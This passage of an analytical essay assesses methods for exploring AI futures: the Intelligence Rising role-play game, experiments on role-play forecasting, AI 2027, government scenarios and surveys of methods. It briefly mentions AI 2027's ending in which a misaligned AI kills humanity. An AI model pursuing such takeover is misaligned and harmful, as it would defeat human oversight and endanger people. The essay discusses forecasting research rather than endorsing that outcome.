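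If the game is for teaching, its evaluation should measure what players learn. The facilitators have the impression that players' beliefs can change a great deal, and that many leave with more respect for uncertainty and cybersecurity. A separate study was meant to test this properly. Gruetzemacher and colleagues cited it in their 2024 preprint as forthcoming work by Mani and others, and the journal version of February 2025 still described it as under way. According to CSER, evaluation of the game includes surveys of participants before and after play.

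Such surveys could show that the game persuades people, but not whether what they come to believe is true. One of the game's stated purposes is to make RTAI and its risks feel more plausible. Avin complained that vivid fiction can anchor people to a misleading future, and a game in which they play the president may well do this more effectively than a film. The warning after each game about the fast timeline was a reasonable safeguard, though it has to counteract the effect of several hours of play.

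### Can role-play predict anything?

In 1999 the New Zealand government split up its state electricity generator. Executives at a private competitor, Contact Energy, role-played the managers of the generating companies to find out how the new market would behave. The result was so different from what the executives believed that they ignored it. One of the company's managers later said that the exercise "had already foretold the future", and Contact was worse off for having ignored it. Green (2002) tells this story in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* to introduce experiments on whether role-play predicts what people in a conflict will do.

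Kesten Green built on earlier work by J. Scott Armstrong, a forecasting researcher at the Wharton School. Both gave people descriptions of real disputes, usually with the names changed, and asked them to choose the outcome from a short list. Some participants, mostly students, read the description and used their judgement. Game theorists received the same material by email. Other participants, also mostly students, were each given a role, such as a union negotiator or a mediator. They formed groups and acted out the dispute until they reached a decision or ran out of time. Green's sessions took about 30 to 90 minutes.

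Across six disputes, the role-play groups chose the real outcome 64% of the time, compared with 37% for game theorists and 28% for unaided judgement. The results came from 158 role-plays with 933 participants, 99 forecasts by 21 game theorists and 207 unaided forecasts by 290 people.

Some game theorists objected that the disputes did not suit their methods. Green's follow-up, *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (2005), added three disputes of types that game theorists had tried to predict before, and dropped an earlier one in which the two sides never met. The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts for the resulting eight disputes and the percentage expected from random guessing.

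| Dispute | Guessing | Unaided judgement | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists seeking state support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| Pay of American football players | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| Appliance maker's plan to sell through supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Takeover of a telephone company | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Investment in new steel plants | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| One employee's pay grievance | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
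| Iraq and Syria over the Euphrates | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses' pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

Role-play came first in every row. Taking the most common answer across groups helped further, making role-play correct in seven of the eight disputes and game theorists correct in three. People had not expected this. Before his talks, Green asked 77 people with an interest in conflicts to guess the hit rates, and their median guesses were 50% for game theorists and 40% for role-play.

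The accuracy of role-play seems to come from the interaction between players. In *Role Thinking*, Green and Armstrong (2011) tested the common advice to put yourself in the other person's shoes. They asked 27 naval postgraduates and 103 second-year students to forecast the outcomes of nine disputes by considering how each side would see the situation, without acting it out. This did not improve their accuracy, but groups of novices who played out the same disputes against each other were right 60% of the time.

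Avin and colleagues cite this line of research as evidence that role-play works, and argue that AI meets the conditions under which it should work best, since the outcome depends on several parties in conflict and the changes may be large. But the experiments tested something much narrower than Intelligence Rising. Each dispute involved one imminent decision by parties whose aims were already on record. The players also had a list of possible answers, and for six of the eight disputes Green or Armstrong compiled the list after the outcome was known. A game about the next decade has no such list, the technology in dispute has to be invented, and part of the result depends on dice and the facilitator's judgement.

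Errors would also build up over a longer game. Suppose role-play predicts each two-year turn correctly 62% of the time, with independent errors. The chance of getting five turns in a row right is then $0.62^5$, or about 9%. This is a rough illustration, and a game can be useful without being right at every step, but a good record on single decisions is little reason to expect a ten-year story to be accurate.

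Armstrong (2001), in *Role Playing*, advises that players should be somewhat similar to the people they represent, which a London student playing a Chinese minister is not. The experiments partly relieve this worry, because Green's students did well even though they were not much like army commanders in Iraq or Syria. However, they worked from a written account of a real dispute, while players of Intelligence Rising have to supply much more of the world themselves.

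Green wanted more tests on conflicts that were still unresolved, and AI has many. Several groups could play out a single pending decision, such as how a government will respond to a particular export ban, and choose from outcomes listed in advance. The exercise would be much smaller than Intelligence Rising, but someone could check the groups' predictions within months.

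## Who has taken up the portfolio approach

Almost no one outside Avin's own circle seems to have taken up his call for a more balanced portfolio of methods for exploring AI's future. Many people have combined such methods since 2019, but they seem to have come to the idea independently.

### Work that cites the review

The clearest follow-up to the review is the game Intelligence Rising, and most of the review's known citations are in papers about that game. Avin and colleagues list the review among the references of their 2020 paper on the early sessions. A grant to Avin from the Centre for Effective Altruism's Long Term Future Fund supported the project, so at least one funder paid for the kind of tool he thought was neglected.

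In their account of 43 games, Gruetzemacher and colleagues cite the review as one of four examples of the limited work that applies foresight methods to catastrophic risks from AI. They use it as background and do not take up its portfolio argument. Avin is an author of both papers, so we can't tell from either whether the argument persuaded anyone else.

The 2024 account seems to offer outside support for role-play. It describes games as "one of the most feasible techniques for anticipating AI futures" and cites a research agenda that Ross Gruetzemacher had led with a different team. For that agenda, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues used the Delphi technique, in which experts answer questions separately, see a summary of everyone's answers and then answer again. The team invited 32 experts, mainly in economics and forecasting, and 15 replied. Twelve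 of them then scored research questions and 29 methods from 1 to 5 for importance and feasibility, though not everyone scored every method. The table gives the average scores for some of the methods.

| Method | Importance | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrids of statistics and judgement | 4.52 | 3.78 |
| Trend extrapolation | 4.07 | 4.40 |
| Scenario analysis | 3.59 | 4.08 |
| Forecasting tournaments | 2.99 | 3.93 |
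| Simulation and role-play games | 2.91 | 4.38 |
| Average of all 29 methods | 3.64 | 3.88 |

The claim about feasibility is accurate, since the experts ranked games sixth. But they ranked games second from last for importance, which the 2024 account leaves out.

Only nine experts scored the importance of games. Their scores had a standard deviation of 1.06, so the standard error is about 0.35. Games scored below the average by roughly twice that, so the low score is probably not just chance, although the exact rank means little. The experts were also judging methods for *forecasting AI progress*, and a method could be poor at that and still serve Avin's aim of widening the range of futures considered.

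Hybrid methods got the highest score for importance, from six experts. This gives some support for combining tools. However, a hybrid merges statistics and judgement into one forecast, while Avin's portfolio can also include tools that produce no forecast. Gruetzemacher and colleagues do not mention his review in their survey of earlier forecasting work.

### AI 2027

The best-known combination of tools is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with four co-authors, who do not present it as an application of Avin's ideas. They used four of the tools he had discussed:

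- The *story* follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over more and more of its research. Writing it as a sequence of events forced the authors to connect technical progress with espionage, politics and public opinion, and lets readers find the exact step they doubt.
- *Trend models* supplied the dates. The authors published separate forecasts of computing power and of when AI would automate programming, and one of their methods extended METR's time horizons.
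- *Expert feedback* came from more than 100 people, including specialists in AI governance and in the technology itself.
- About 25 *tabletop exercises* let the authors watch people play governments and companies in a crisis, for which there is no trend to extrapolate.

It is hard to tell from the finished story how much the exercises changed it, but combining four tools did not lead to the middle ground that Avin wanted people to map. The story has two endings, which together come very close to the half-pipe of doom. In one, a misaligned AI kills humanity. In the other, people keep control of superintelligence and go on to settle the solar system, with a small group holding most of the power.

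This is evidence against the hope that varied tools will lead to varied futures, at least when one small team chooses the tools and decides what to take from them. It doesn't prove that the endings are wrong.

The authors have since revised their dates in both directions. In April 2025, their median estimates were somewhat later than 2027, which was closer to their single most likely year. At the end of that year they replaced their model with one that put the full automation of programming a few years later. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* brought the dates sharply forward. All its authors now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Before the update, even the author with the earliest dates had given such AI only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The update's estimates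 of the chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually everything before 2028 range from 35% to 65%.

The main evidence behind this last change was an estimate of how much AI is already speeding up research at one company. There is no sign that new stories or exercises contributed much. This shows one advantage of publishing models alongside the story. Forecasts from a model can be revised by eighteen months when the evidence changes, but a story called *AI 2027* is tied to its date, and people who knew only the story would have missed both revisions.

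### Other games and scenarios

Other groups have built AI games. On 3 December 2024, thirty students, teachers and staff at the Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences (HvA) played a "megagame", a role-play for a large group. HvA's *Age of Intelligence* describes five teams representing world powers and technology companies, with an environmental activist and an investigative journalist as extra roles. They played nine rounds in three hours. During the game, the game master announced that a cyberattack had grounded all air traffic, so teams could no longer send representatives across the room to negotiate.

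The Amsterdam game included poorer countries, which had smaller research budgets and fewer skilled people, whereas the four standard teams in Intelligence Rising are all American or Chinese. One interviewee suggested that it is easy to let morals slide when there are material goals to pursue, which resembles what Avin's group saw when players deployed dangerous AI. This is only one remark from one session, and the game does little to test the findings from Intelligence Rising because the organisers designed it to teach ethics and planned to interview players about what they had learned.

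The British government used scenario planning. Shortly before the Bletchley summit in 2023, the Government Office for Science published *Future Risks of Frontier AI*, with five scenarios for 2030. They differ in how capable and safe AI is, who controls it, how widely people use it and how well countries cooperate. In one scenario AI is highly capable but unpredictable, in another it severely disrupts jobs, and in a third it disappoints its users. This one exercise covered more of the outcomes between utopia and catastrophe than *AI 2027* did with four tools, probably because the civil servants set out to cover a range, while Kokotajlo's group wanted to describe the course of events it found most plausible.

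Some researchers have combined tools on a smaller scale. Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos (2024) combined fiction with a survey in *My Future with My Chatbot*. They asked 106 people in the United States to write a short story of at least 1,000 characters about the effects of personal chatbots, and to explain why those effects mattered to them. The stories had to be creative but believable, and the writers of the best tenth received an extra two dollars. The researchers sorted the effects into themes and examined how they varied with the writers' backgrounds and attitudes to AI. They considered rarely mentioned effects as well as common ones, because an effect that few people mentioned might matter a great deal to a particular group.

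The work of Kieslich and colleagues comes close to what Avin asked for, though they do not cite him. It gives ordinary people the freedom of fiction and then treats the results as data. *Scenarios of AI and Scenarios of the Society* (2024) proposes that planners develop scenarios of the technology alongside scenarios of the society that receives it. It draws on the history of atomic technology and the world of the 1930s to argue that a technology affects people through the world around them.

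### Later comparisons of methods

In *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies*, Azin and Zandhessami (2025) looked for eight foresight methods in national AI strategies. If their count is right, governments were already mixing methods when Avin wrote.

| Method | Share of strategies |
|---|---|
| Expert panels | 80% |
| Horizon scanning (looking for early signs of change) | 65% |
| Scenario development | 55% |
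| Technology roadmapping | 45% |
| Trend extrapolation | 40% |
| Participatory workshops | 35% |
| Delphi studies | 25% |
| Cross-impact analysis (how one event alters the chances of others) | 20% |

These shares add up to 365%, so the average strategy used between three and four of the methods. This count is generous because the two researchers who coded each document included "implicit" uses, where a government seemed to apply a method without naming it. Azin and Zandhessami give their sample as "15-20" strategies but list 20. They chose the countries for variety, so the percentages do not represent governments in general.

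The study cannot show whether the review had any influence. According to the list, at least seven of the strategies came out before the review, and none is later than 2021. The eight categories also leave out games and fiction, so the study would not have counted a role-play run by a government. The results do fit Avin's complaint about participation, since expert panels, horizon scanning and scenarios tended to appear together, while workshops were less closely associated with the other methods.

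A broader comparison came from RAND, an American research organisation that has used scenarios and wargames since the Cold War. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed expert surveys, prediction markets, models based on computing power, and scenarios. They conclude that forecasting draws on too narrow a set of methods and disciplines, and want to involve historians of technology, cognitive scientists and others. They do not mention Avin's review in their summary or introduction. He saw a shortage of role-play, whereas they mainly want independent tests of influential models and faster, more reliable measurement of what AI can do.

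Sarma and colleagues are more helpful than Avin on how to combine tools. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability, and Sarma and colleagues think governments should use AI forecasts in the same way, to pick out scenarios that are plausible, serious and hard to prepare for. They also want forecasts that depend on decisions, because an official who hears that an event has a 20% chance of happening learns little about whether a particular policy would change that. They suggest agreeing in advance on signs that should make planners reconsider, such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own. METR's time horizon is now about a working week, so that sign may appear soon.

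The RAND review is not a systematic one, and language models from three companies wrote most of the text under the researchers' direction. The researchers checked every reference after finding that the models sometimes invented them. The researchers saw no consistent slant in the models' errors but acknowledged that all the models might share blind spots.

### Does combining tools help?

Forecasting methods can have the same problem. Sarma and colleagues argue that the move towards earlier dates is more convincing because it appears in several independent methods. But the researchers who answer surveys, the people who bet in prediction markets and the people who build models all see the same new AI systems and read many of the same forecasts. How much this matters has a definite mathematical answer.

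Suppose that $n$ methods each estimate the same quantity, that their errors all have variance $\sigma^2$, and that any two of the errors have correlation $\rho$. The error of the average then has variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\bigl(1+(n-1)\rho\bigr)$$

With four methods and independent errors, $\rho = 0$ and the variance is $\sigma^2/4$, a cut of 75%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the variance is $\sigma^2(1+2.4)/4 = 0.85\,\sigma^2$, a cut of only 15%. The typical error, the square root of the variance, halves in the first case and shrinks by about 8% in the second.

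Adding more methods of the same sort helps little. If their errors had a correlation of 0.8, for example, averaging any number of them would cut the variance by at most 20%, whereas averaging two methods with independent errors would cut it by 50%. Surveys, tournaments and trend-based forecasts have all underestimated recent AI progress, which suggests that their errors are far from independent. A portfolio should therefore add methods that fail for different reasons, even if this keeps it small.

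None of this applies directly to Avin's aim, which is to widen the range of futures people consider. That aim gives no reason to average the scenarios, and an odd one that would spoil an average may be the most useful in the set. The right test is whether people who use several tools think of more futures that are both plausible and different from one another.

The nearest thing to such a test is a brainstorming experiment. In *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026) ran ten workshops in which 54 people listed the possible effects of a chatbot companion and of a system for allocating donated kidneys. Some teams used a "futures wheel", starting from one change and repeatedly asking what would follow from it. Others imagined what a particular person affected by the system would see, think and feel, or brainstormed freely.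 The researchers scored the results for qualities including plausibility and uniqueness. Help from AI improved the teams' work on the chatbot but made little difference for the kidney system, where expertise mattered more.

Govers and colleagues tested AI assistance, but nobody seems to have tested whether several tools are better than one. Such an experiment would not be hard to set up. Some groups could spend a day on one tool while others split the day among three. Judges who did not know which approach each group had used could then count the distinct, plausible futures on each group's list. A few years later, someone could check how many of the events that had happened were on the lists, which would directly measure how much surprise each approach had prevented.
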